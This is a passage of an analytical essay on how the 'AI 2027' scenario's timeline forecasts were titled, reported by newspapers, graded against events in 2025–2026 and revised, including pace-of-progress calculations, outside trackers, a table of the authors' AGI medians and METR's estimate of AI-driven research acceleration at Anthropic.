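One critic thought the title "AI 2027" would attract short-term attention but destroy the authors' credibility in 2027 and hurt other people who were trying to warn about AI. Another reader, on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it a little disingenuous to choose the most likely year when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The reader added that a date between 2028 and 2030 would have kept the story relevant for longer.

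A co-author replied that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast was acceptable if the writers were open about it. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because the team preferred to give one person the final say rather than design a story by committee. The co-author conceded that pushing for a date between the authors' views would probably have been reasonable. The team had held a survey to choose the name, and one member had preferred *What Superintelligence Looks Like*. A more sympathetic reader doubted that the title mattered much, arguing that nobody would hold the year against the authors if AI had obviously changed everything by the end of 2027, and that calling the story *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped them if it hadn't.

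The percentile rule is a reasonable test of whether a forecast is honest, but it does little to help readers understand the forecast. A date at the 15th percentile will be too early in 85 futures out of 100, and each time, people who read it as a prediction will think the authors were wrong. The rule depends on forecasters being open about the rest of the forecast, and a footnote was not prominent enough for a claim that most people would see as a headline. Leaving the year out of the title would have avoided the problem and lost little.

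On 22 November 2025, the team added a note to the foreword. It begins "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built" and links to their latest forecasts. One reader had urged them to rename the scenario and publicize the change, so that people would notice that their views had changed. Kokotajlo thought this would take a lot of effort to repeat something they had said from the beginning. He preferred to publish more scenarios, and the team was then working on an "AI 2032" built around Lifland's median.

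### What the newspapers compared

The note didn't prevent the next misunderstanding. In January 2026, soon after the AI Futures Model came out, several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed their predictions. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a typical example, reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

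AI Futures Project published a correction that month, addressed to the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*, with some of the same complaints about the *Washington Post*. It listed these errors:

- Some articles implied that the authors had been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027.
- Some compared the old mode with the new model's date when every input is set to its median. The *Washington Post* also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.
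- Some treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's forecast, although the site was showing results for Lifland's inputs.

The change is much smaller if we compare like with like. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder had already been 2030 when *AI 2027* came out, so a date in the early 2030s was a delay of a few years at most. For AGI, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The newspapers were right to report that the authors had moved their dates later, but exaggerated how far.

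The Irish Examiner quoted Kokotajlo's explanation that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", which contradicts the comparison earlier in the same article. A careful editor might have noticed, but the authors accepted part of the blame because they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode. A journalist looking for a before and an after would easily have found the old mode and the new median. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's results by default. A small table at the top of the announcement, with the old and new medians for the same person and the same milestone, would have helped more.

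### What to publish beside the story

A full distribution gives readers the most information. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he saw only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. No single year summarizes this forecast well. Most people would take "four years from now" to mean something like three to five years, but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to the next year or so and another 10% to dates more than 25 years away.

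It can help to divide the distribution into periods that matter to the reader. For an American official, Kokotajlo's forecast comes to this:

| When it arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current presidential term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later or never | 24% |

An official who sees the table will probably not plan only for the next term, even though it is the most likely one. Even four numbers may be too many for a wider audience. A sentence with two dates, such as "it could happen before 2030, and it will probably happen before 2040", loses most of the detail but is still hard to mistake for a prediction of one year.

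A distribution from a model also leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, and forecasters have to add this by hand. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He also made the time from the automated coder to AI that matches top experts at least six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case real research has delays that the model lacks. In most simulations he also set an upper limit on this time, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research.

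His co-authors adjusted the same model differently. Lifland moved the automated coder's arrival later to allow for unknown mistakes and training data shortages. Kokotajlo moved it one month earlier and became slightly more confident. A single team forecast would have hidden these differences, so it is useful to publish each author's view under their own name. Readers can then also see when an apparent change in the team's forecast is only a change in who is speaking, as happened with the website in January.

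Ranges across authors can still mislead. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That range runs from the lowest individual forecast to the highest. The true probability could easily lie outside it, because people who share a model and talk every week may all be too high or too low. The update's opening paragraphs give the probabilities and state the assumption of no deliberate slowdown, but its title is *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, and anyone who sees only the title will remember one year.

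Publishing several scenarios with different dates makes it harder to mistake one story for the forecast, but writing them takes a lot of work. The team's next big scenario was *Plan A*, which is a recommendation and so can't serve the purpose intended for "AI 2032". Tetlock's results also suggest that readers of five vivid scenarios will give each of them too much probability. The author should therefore publish a probability for each scenario and for "none of these".

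The same applies to branches within a scenario. Two endings of similar length, like those of *AI 2027*, look equally likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the authors gave a 30% chance to a superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2027. If it did, they would give 50% to something like the race ending, 20% to something like the slowdown ending, and 30% to everything else. The race ending would then have a 15% chance and the slowdown ending 6%, leaving 79% for futures the scenario doesn't show. These percentages are for broad types of ending, and would be far lower if they also required details such as the bioweapon in 2030 and the AI's exact goals.

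### Forecasts with a condition

A date can also mislead when it depends on an assumption the reader doesn't know about. The *AI 2027* team's supplementary materials implied that its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but the team hadn't thought much about them. In August 2026 they chose to forecast the fastest technically feasible pace, because they thought this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

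The choice can change the numbers a lot. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 50 of them, AI could reach some milestone by the end of 2027 if companies went at full speed, and in the other 50 it couldn't. Fast progress alarms governments, so they impose a slowdown in 30 of the 50 fast futures but in only 5 of the slow ones. If every slowdown delays the milestone past 2027, there are three different answers:

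| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Could AI reach the milestone by the end of 2027 at full speed? | 50/100 = 50% |
| Will AI reach it by then? | 20/100 = 20% |
| Will AI reach it by then, if no government imposes a slowdown? | 20/65 = 31% |

The last figure is lower than 50% because in many of the futures without a slowdown, progress was too slow to frighten anybody. The team's August wording fits the 50% question best, since their model simulates research and computing power but leaves out politics. In November they wrote "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which a reader could take for the 31% question. The two wordings also differ on unintended slowdowns. If a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories and so slowed AI down, the November forecast would seem to count as a miss, but the August forecast might not.

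Separating the technical question from the political one is useful to a government, which needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. It also lets people who disagree about politics compare their views of the technology. But the condition gives forecasters an excuse if a milestone is late, because almost any year will contain some law, court case or company decision that slowed something down. Lifland and colleagues are also campaigning for a slowdown, and called in the same post for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeed, nobody will be able to check directly whether the milestone would have arrived in 2027.

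A forecaster can reduce this problem by defining the condition in advance, for instance as a law or agreement that delays the leading company's next big training run by at least three months. Publishing an unconditional forecast as well, even a rough one, would be better still, because most readers will assume they are reading one.

### Whether to plan for early dates or for all of them

People who accept a wide distribution can still disagree about how to plan for it. One view is that planners should stop choosing between short and long timelines and prepare for the whole range. Well-informed people have disagreed about timelines for years, and even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, had an 80% interval spanning more than two decades at the start of 2026. Slow preparations, such as building a research field, training students and rising through a government department, may be worth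 starting even if AI could arrive before they produce results.

A book might need five years to be written, published and have some influence. If there is a 20% chance that AI transforms the world before then and makes the book useless, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. That loss is modest compared with the difference in value between a good project and a mediocre one. Planners should also expect different leaders by 2035, and perhaps different leading AI companies, so a plan that depends on today's officials may not last.

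Some people agree with the wide distribution but would still put most of their effort into early dates. One of them, who gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, argued that an early arrival is more dangerous, and also easier to prepare for because less will have changed by then. Work aimed at an early date also tends to remain useful if AI comes late, whereas a ten-year project is little help if AI comes in three years.

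Much of this disagreement is about how much good the work does in each future. Suppose an early arrival has a 25% chance. If an hour of work does as much good in early futures as in late ones, early futures account for a quarter of the expected benefit. If it does four times as much good in early futures, they account for (4 × 0.25)/(4 × 0.25 + 0.75), or 57%. A planner who thinks a late arrival is three times as likely can therefore still reasonably spend most of the budget preparing for an early one. Nobody has a good way to measure how much more good an hour of work does in early futures, and the ratio will differ between projects, so it makes sense for people with different skills to choose differently.

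The November forecasts strengthen the case for early dates. If AI that matches top experts made the book useless, a 35% chance of such AI before 2028 would reduce the book's expected value to at most 65% of what it would otherwise be, and a 65% chance would reduce it to 35%. But those forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so someone who expects a slowdown would give the book better odds.

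## Grading a scenario against events

A scenario with predictions for every few months can give people evidence about whether to plan for early dates before those dates arrive. On 12 February 2026, ten months after *AI 2027* came out, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. As they explained on the AI Futures Project blog, the forecaster writes a detailed trajectory of how the future will probably go, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it or going in a different direction entirely. If events are following it, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving compared with the story and shifts the rest of the forecast earlier or later to match. Lifland and Kokotajlo use this method alongside their models to forecast AI, so each grade also gives them new dates.

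### Calculating the pace of progress

The pace of progress is the speed of real events relative to the scenario. At 1x events keep up with the story, and at 0.5x they move half as fast. For a single indicator, a grader can find when the story reached today's real value and compare how long each took. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI's valuation was at that level in October. Counting from the start of April, about two and a half months of the story took a little over six months in reality, a pace of roughly 0.4x. (Lifland put the team's own figure at 44% in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.)

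To rescale the rest of the story, the forecaster divides the remaining waits by the pace:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) / pace

In *AI 2027*, takeoff lasts for the whole of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 0.65x, the 21 months become about 32 and the 33 become about 51, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The result changes a lot with the pace:

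| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (the scenario) | January 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 0.9x | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.75x | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65x | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.58x | April 2028 | December 2029 |

This calculation assumes that events will keep falling behind the scenario at the same rate as they have so far. The authors thought this a little too simple, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down. When they allowed for that slowdown in the AI Futures Model, the predicted date of takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

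A low grade can also come from a single delay rather than a consistently slower pace. At the end of 2025, nine months in, a pace of 0.65x meant the world had covered just under six months of the scenario and was about three months behind. If it stays three months behind, takeoff begins in April 2027, eight months earlier than the table gives for 0.65x. One grade can't distinguish these two cases, but a later one can help. After 16 months, a world still three months behind would have a pace of 13/16, or about 0.81x, while a consistently slower one would still be at 0.65x.

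### What the two gradings found

The February grading covered 15 numerical predictions. Averaging the results by category gave 58–66% of the predicted pace, which its authors summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures, which give less weight to computing power. Computing power was mostly on pace, and if its seven predictions averaged exactly 100%, the other eight averaged about 53%. The choice between 65% and 75% moves the projected start of takeoff by four months.

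The main results were:

| Indicator | In the scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | Rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| 80% time horizon | A path that leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly ahead of that path | 1.04x |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
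| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44x |
| Uplift in AI software research | Rises during 2025 | Ended 2025 about where the story began | 0.17x |
| Computing power | Grows quickly, with a much larger training run | Grew quickly, probably without the larger run | Mostly on pace |

The main doubt about the computing power forecasts is the size of the largest training run. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that the leading company's public model in late 2025 would have used 10²⁷ operations in training, about 50 times as many as GPT-4.

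The pace figure for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. It was 1.04x, but it would be 0.66x against the mistaken curve that the team originally published. Two of the team's models also give different 80% time horizons for the end of 2026 in the scenario. The original model, set to the speed of the story, gives about three working weeks, while the newer one gives about a year, which is about 17 times as long. A reader asked which of them was the prediction. The choice matters because the team could call the same result on pace using one model and far behind using the other.

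In July 2026 AI Futures Project added a note to the grading post that revised the pace to about 75%. Its fuller regrading on 16 August put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the indicators and the way of averaging. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Uplift was still far behind the other indicators, and the largest error was in public attention to AI. A pace below 100% means that the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. This was an unusual mistake at the time, since Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months.

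### Claims without numbers

The authors also checked the story sentence by sentence. For mid-2025, they had predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, but that few people would use them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July with an animation of it booking a trip, and it struggled to find users. Coding agents did much better, as predicted. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code had annualised revenue of over $500 million. The authors also judged the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate.

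Some of the story's claims were wrong. Its leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors thought the real lead among American companies was two months at most. A reader added that the best coding agents now reached the public within about a month, whereas the story had suggested a long period of secret use. One author agreed and said they had forgotten to mention it. The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was the least accurate, because there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects or prioritized acquiring computing power. Two of the chapter's details were about right: the best Chinese models were about seven months behind, compared with six in the story, and the authors still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power.

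Other claims were too vague to grade cleanly. In the story, companies update their models "frequently", and the authors counted this as correct because releases had become more frequent. One reader, who had taken the word to mean every day or week, gave the claim a B or B−. The authors had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded behaviour that users had provoked, but users were only partly responsible for Grok's, so the authors left open whether the prediction had failed.

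They graded themselves more generously on bioweapons. They judged the prediction that AI could substantially help terrorists to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to stricter safety levels. A reader objected in a comment on the AI Futures Project post that Anthropic had only said it "could not rule out" the need for the stricter level. The reader is right, because the prediction was about ability, and a precaution is weaker evidence of ability than a measurement.

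Another reader found a conflict between the grades for the scenario's numbers and those for its prose. On the team's graph, the story's Agent-1 has an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month, which no real model had come near by the end of 2025. The authors still marked most of the sentences about Agent-1 as correct. A claim such as "good at many things but great at helping with AI research" can fit a much weaker model than the one they had in mind, so a scenario's prose will usually be graded as more accurate than its numbers.

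### Whether one speed makes sense

An average of about 0.65x doesn't describe most of the indicators in the table. Revenue and time horizons were slightly ahead, while valuation and uplift were far behind. A single speed summarizes these indicators poorly because they differ partly in what they measure, not just because of noise, and some matter much more than others for the date of takeoff. For example, the low public attention to AI found in a survey would delay the automation of coding only very indirectly, if at all. A bad forecast of attention should therefore count against the scenario's accuracy, but it shouldn't move the rescaled dates.

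Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, made a similar point about uplift in *Is AI 2027 Coming True?* He argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, since the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. In his view, the 65% figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. He first wrote that actual uplift was only 17% of the forecast, but Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied that he had misread the number. They said it was a pace of progress, and was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of what uplift had been in April 2025. (Lifland's reply called it "17% slower", which would be 0.83x, but his explanation only makes sense for 0.17x.) Newman corrected his post and said he should have contacted them first.

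Revising the estimate of the starting point can distort the grade. Suppose a scenario says that AI makes research 10% faster at publication and 30% faster nine months later, but the true figures turn out to be 3% and 12%. If the scenario's curve is exponential, it reaches 12% after 1.5 months, so the graded pace is 1.5/9, or about 0.17 times the scenario's. But the real speedup quadrupled over those nine months, while the scenario's only tripled. At that rate, it would reach 30% in another six months. The world is therefore about six months behind the scenario and slowly catching up, whereas rescaling by the graded pace would turn a 21-month wait for a later milestone into more than ten years.

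Kokotajlo was therefore right that 17% makes progress look much slower than it was. But Newman also had a point, because the lower starting level was an error in the forecast and leaves further to go. Two figures for uplift would be clearer, one for how many months it is behind the scenario and one for how fast it is growing. The forecasters admitted in August that "pace" was not a natural way to describe uplift, but they kept it in the average.

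Even an indicator that anyone can look up may change quickly. A few months after the February grading, Lifland thought valuations had gone from 44% of the scenario's pace to roughly matching it. He relied on private share sales, which valued OpenAI and Anthropic at a bit above $1 trillion each, close to the scenario's figure for April 2026. A reader who counted only valuations the companies had announced put OpenAI at $852 billion.

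### Dropping old predictions

For the August regrading, the team removed some predictions whose dates had passed, mainly benchmark scores for mid-2025 and computing power for late 2025. They also left out the computing power of the story's Chinese company because they had too little data. They began to estimate uplift separately for public models and for models that companies use internally.

Whether to drop a settled prediction from the grade depends on the grade's purpose. *AI 2027* predicted that the score on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points by mid-2025, and it rose 2.5, about a fifth of that. That result is fixed and has little to do with how fast AI was progressing in August 2026, so a forecaster estimating the current speed should drop it. But a reader judging the accuracy of *AI 2027* should keep it, because dropping old results gradually erases the record of misses.

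The change also makes the two grades hard to compare. Removing the benchmark miss would have raised the average, but removing computing power, which had mostly been on pace, might have lowered it. A rise from about 65% to 75% could mean that AI progress had sped up, that events were running a constant few months behind the scenario, or that the team was now averaging different things. The team could have measured the effect of the new rules by also scoring the August data under the February rules.

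### Right speed, wrong story

A scenario can get the pace of events roughly right and still be wrong about where they lead. Two scenarios could predict the same revenue, time horizons and data centres up to the end of 2026, then diverge. In one, AI takes over AI research. In the other, research turns out to need skills that AI can't learn from coding. If real progress up to then runs at 0.75x the predicted pace, both scenarios get the same grade, but only the first gives a takeoff, in 2027, when its dates are rescaled to that pace.

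One of Newman's readers thought *AI 2027* had this problem. The reader saw it as two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a massive jump, and thought that being right about the first would not imply being right about the second. Newman wrote that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect something slower and messier make the same predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland objected that this would mean nobody could have evidence for either view before then. He expected plenty of evidence, though he worried that people would fail to notice it without "obvious smoking guns". Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and changed his text to say the predictions do not diverge "much" before then.

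Lifland is probably right that evidence will come, but few of the predictions for 2025 provided it, probably because both sides expected most of them to come true. Whether AI makes research as a whole faster is a more useful test, but that indicator has the worst data. The authors were fairly modest about this in February, guessing that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

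The third of their four steps is supposed to catch a story that is going wrong about what happens, not just when, since the forecaster is meant to calculate a speed only if events are roughly following the trajectory. But the authors never said how many failures like the China chapter would show that events weren't following it. In August they decided that things were still roughly on track, which seems fair for the technical part of the story but less so for the geopolitical part.

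### Graders outside the project

*Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025), the earliest of the outside gradings, found the predictions for August late by "weeks, not months". It compared the forecast of 65% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, with actual scores of 62% in late September and 70% in early October. On SWE-bench Verified, it compared the forecast of 85% with an actual score of 82%.

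Commenters found three problems. The scenario had used the original OSWorld, while the new scores came from a repaired version, on which one older model scored 8 points higher and another 7 points lower. The 82% came from a method that makes many attempts in parallel and picks one. With that method Claude Opus 4.1 scored 80%, whereas the authors of *AI 2027* credited it with 74.5%. And nobody had settled whether "August" meant the beginning or the end of the month. The post's author accepted that progress might be about 25% slower than predicted, one critic calculated 33%, and the same critic got over 60% by extending only the last few months. (The units differ too. Taking five months instead of four is 25% longer, but the pace is 0.8x, which is 20% slower.)

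*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in April, follows 53 predictions. AI agents gather evidence every week, and the author, who works on AI adoption in Hamburg, approves each status change.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The author counts 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track, and calls this broadly in line with the 65% from February. But the 65% is a speed and the 51% is a share of claims, so one can't really support the other. The share also depends on which predictions are counted. Without the "emerging" and untestable ones, it is 27 of 31, or 87%. The author also writes that most predictions about AI's abilities are running behind, although only four of the 53 are graded that way. Some of the late ones may be graded "emerging" instead,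 which would make that category lenient.

The tracker claims that risks are arriving before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown security flaws in software without human help. The tracker matches this with the scenario's description of Agent-2 in early 2027 and calls it about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matches it with a sentence in the scenario's late 2025 chapter, which says that training Agent-1 for coding also makes it a good hacker. On that reading, it was a few months late. The evidence for the tracker's claim therefore depends heavily on which passage the grader picks.

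FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had contributed the latest dates to the original timelines forecast, found many parallels between the story and real events in its update. Some were close. In the story, the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with the leading AI company in early 2026, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. A looser parallel involves officials in the story sidelining people sympathetic to AI safety in May 2027. FutureSearch compared this with the US government's attempt in February 2026 to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which a judge blocked. Anyone who looks for parallels in a long story about AI and politics will find some, and FutureSearch admitted that it could not measure how many details were right.

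### Rules for a fair grading

A few more words in the original predictions could have prevented most of these disputes. Each prediction should specify the version of the test, the number of attempts allowed, whose report counts, the last day that counts, and what happens if the test changes or is discontinued. Even official results can change after publication, as when Epoch AI raised its end-of-2025 result for OSWorld from 66.3% to 72.6%. The cut-off for evidence should be equally clear. The February grading stopped at the end of 2025, but Lifland described its uplift figure as a best guess for February 2026.

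Graders should also separate predictions from facts that were already true at publication. *AI 2027* has several paragraphs on how companies train a model to predict text and then to follow a written specification. Its authors called this an easy prediction because it "was already true at the time we published", but it would be better not to count it as a prediction. Suppose a scenario makes 20 claims, eight of which were already true, and six of the other twelve come true. It scores 70% if the eight old facts are counted and 50% if they are excluded.

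It helps to decide beforehand what would change a verdict. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and states what evidence would reverse each rating. *AI 2027* could do the same for its third step, for instance by stating that three failed chapters in a row would mean the story is wrong and not merely slow. It should also set the weights for each category before the results are known.

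Finally, a grader should publish the spreadsheet, as the *AI 2027* team did both times. Newman could question the 65% only because he could see the 17% behind it, and anyone who thinks computing power deserves more weight can recalculate the average. Old predictions should stay in the spreadsheet, with a note of when and why the team stopped counting them, so that a reader can calculate the current speed and see the full record.

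## Recording and testing changes of mind

A forecaster's beliefs need the same kind of record as the predictions in a scenario, because a new date is hard to interpret without the old one and the reason for the change. A useful entry gives the date of the revision, the milestone, the statistic (a mode, a median or a probability by some year), the old and new values, and the reason. It also notes whether the milestone's definition, the forecasting model or any condition on the forecast changed at the same time. Otherwise, a reader could easily mistake the effect of a new forecasting model for news about AI.

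The reason for a change of mind should be specific enough for someone else to check which belief was wrong and by how much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding some arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by then. Instead, the doubling time had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, without any very large jump, so he concluded that progress was faster than before but not much faster. A later revision, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reports that its author had expected time horizons on cheap, easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but that they now seemed to be about 20 times as long.

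### The medians from 2018 to 2026

When AI Futures Project corrected the newspapers in January 2026, Lifland also compiled a history of his and Kokotajlo's medians for AGI. The table adds the team's three later updates. A dash means the history has no separate entry for that date.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – | None; inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
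| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | None; inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – | None; the forecast was for a "point of no return" |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland thought people in AI safety were biased towards short timelines |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 | Lifland had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – | None, but Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI |
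| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: "I forget exactly why"; probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 | Lifland: "I forget why"; partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 | Early results from the timelines model; high RE-Bench scores |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – | The argument behind the benchmarks-and-gaps model |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the two finished models gave early dates |
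| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | A conversation with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events were slower than *AI 2027*; Lifland: first results from the AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | None new |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; for Kokotajlo, also Claude Opus 4.6 |
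| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 (range across authors) | 35–65% before 2028 (range across authors) | METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic |

The early rows are much less reliable than the later ones. A 30% chance by 2040 is compatible with a median of 2055 or 2100, and Lifland marked his guess of 2070 with a question mark. Kokotajlo's entries also cover several milestones, including parity between human and machine intelligence, a point of no return, and the automation of 99% of remote jobs, so some of the apparent 20-year move in his median during 2020 could come from comparing two different events. Even simple facts are hard to recover afterwards. The history quotes Kokotajlo as saying he joined OpenAI in early 2022, but its next entry gives the date as late 2022.

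Lifland moved his median earlier by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, and 15 of those years came from the two revisions he could no longer fully explain. He was honest to write "I forget" rather than invent a reason, but without his full reasons it is hard to judge whether he was right to move. In 2021 he had discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those with short timelines. Three years later he shortened his own timeline partly because he was spending time with such people. They may have given him good arguments, or he may have gradually adopted the opinions around him, and a brief note written in 2024 could have settled which.

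### April and August 2026

The team's April update begins "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which was a fair point after a year in which both medians had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project listed four reasons:

- METR had released a new version of its time horizon measure.
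- The data now included Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Both forecasters had shortened their estimate of the doubling time, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo had lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need.

These four amount to two changes of belief, because the new measure and the new models were the main reasons for the shorter doubling time. A reader who counted them as four independent pieces of evidence would think the case stronger than it was. Only Kokotajlo lowered the requirement. A record would be more useful if it showed how many months each change contributed.

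The update also mentioned supporting evidence that didn't go into the model. Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and some AI company researchers whom the team respected were still predicting automated AI research sooner than the team did. The team gave these predictions a little weight. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some people expecting it should count slightly in its favour. This reasoning is sound, but a forecaster should update only on new evidence, and those researchers had been making such predictions for some time. The new evidence was that they had repeated them as the dates got closer.

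In August the team wrote that its timelines had barely changed, only becoming slightly shorter. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved about seven months earlier, and Lifland's about half a year. The basis for these forecasts had changed much more, including the switch to uplift, the new condition of no deliberate slowdown and the allowance for training time. The team had also corrected an approximation that made some dates too early, and Lifland had raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves after seeing early results from a new test. Some of these changes made the dates earlier and others made them later, so a record of only the medians would show little change. The comparison the team published with the AI Futures Model in December 2025, which divided a five-year shift among its causes, is a better example to follow.

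### METR's estimate

Three months later the dates moved a great deal. On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), that METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies it evaluates give it access and free use of their models.

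METR's main measurement used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Before October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it. Afterwards they gained about 29 points a year, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

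From these two figures, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. As a rough check, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives 1.72x. To compare this with *AI 2027*, the team used its model to reconstruct the scenario's approximate course. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, the reconstruction reaches 1.7x around April 2027, which puts the real world five months ahead. By the measure used in the earlier gradings, the world had covered 24 months of the scenario in 19, a pace of about 1.26x. Yet in August, uplift had been one of the indicators furthest behind. The two measures differ, since one covers software research and the other overall progress, but it is striking that one outside investigation could move the estimate from behind the scenario to ahead of it.

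Saying that overall progress is 1.7x faster is also a much bigger claim than saying that people's work is. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for progress to double in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to do all the accelerating. Suppose compute used to provide between a third and a half of progress. To double the total, algorithms would then have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
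2. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, its speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the researchers need more and more help just to keep up the new rate. After several months of this, Cotra guessed that the necessary speed-up was about 10 times.

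Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12x, which Cotra thought matched surprisingly well. But in August, Kokotajlo had estimated the speed-up for coding at 2x and thought 20x would be enough for an automated coder. It is hard to believe that the speed-up for researchers' work as a whole rose from less than 2x to 10x in three months. Either his August estimate was much too low, or one of Cotra's three steps is wrong, or something other than AI explains more of the acceleration than METR thought.

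### Fitting the model to the surprise

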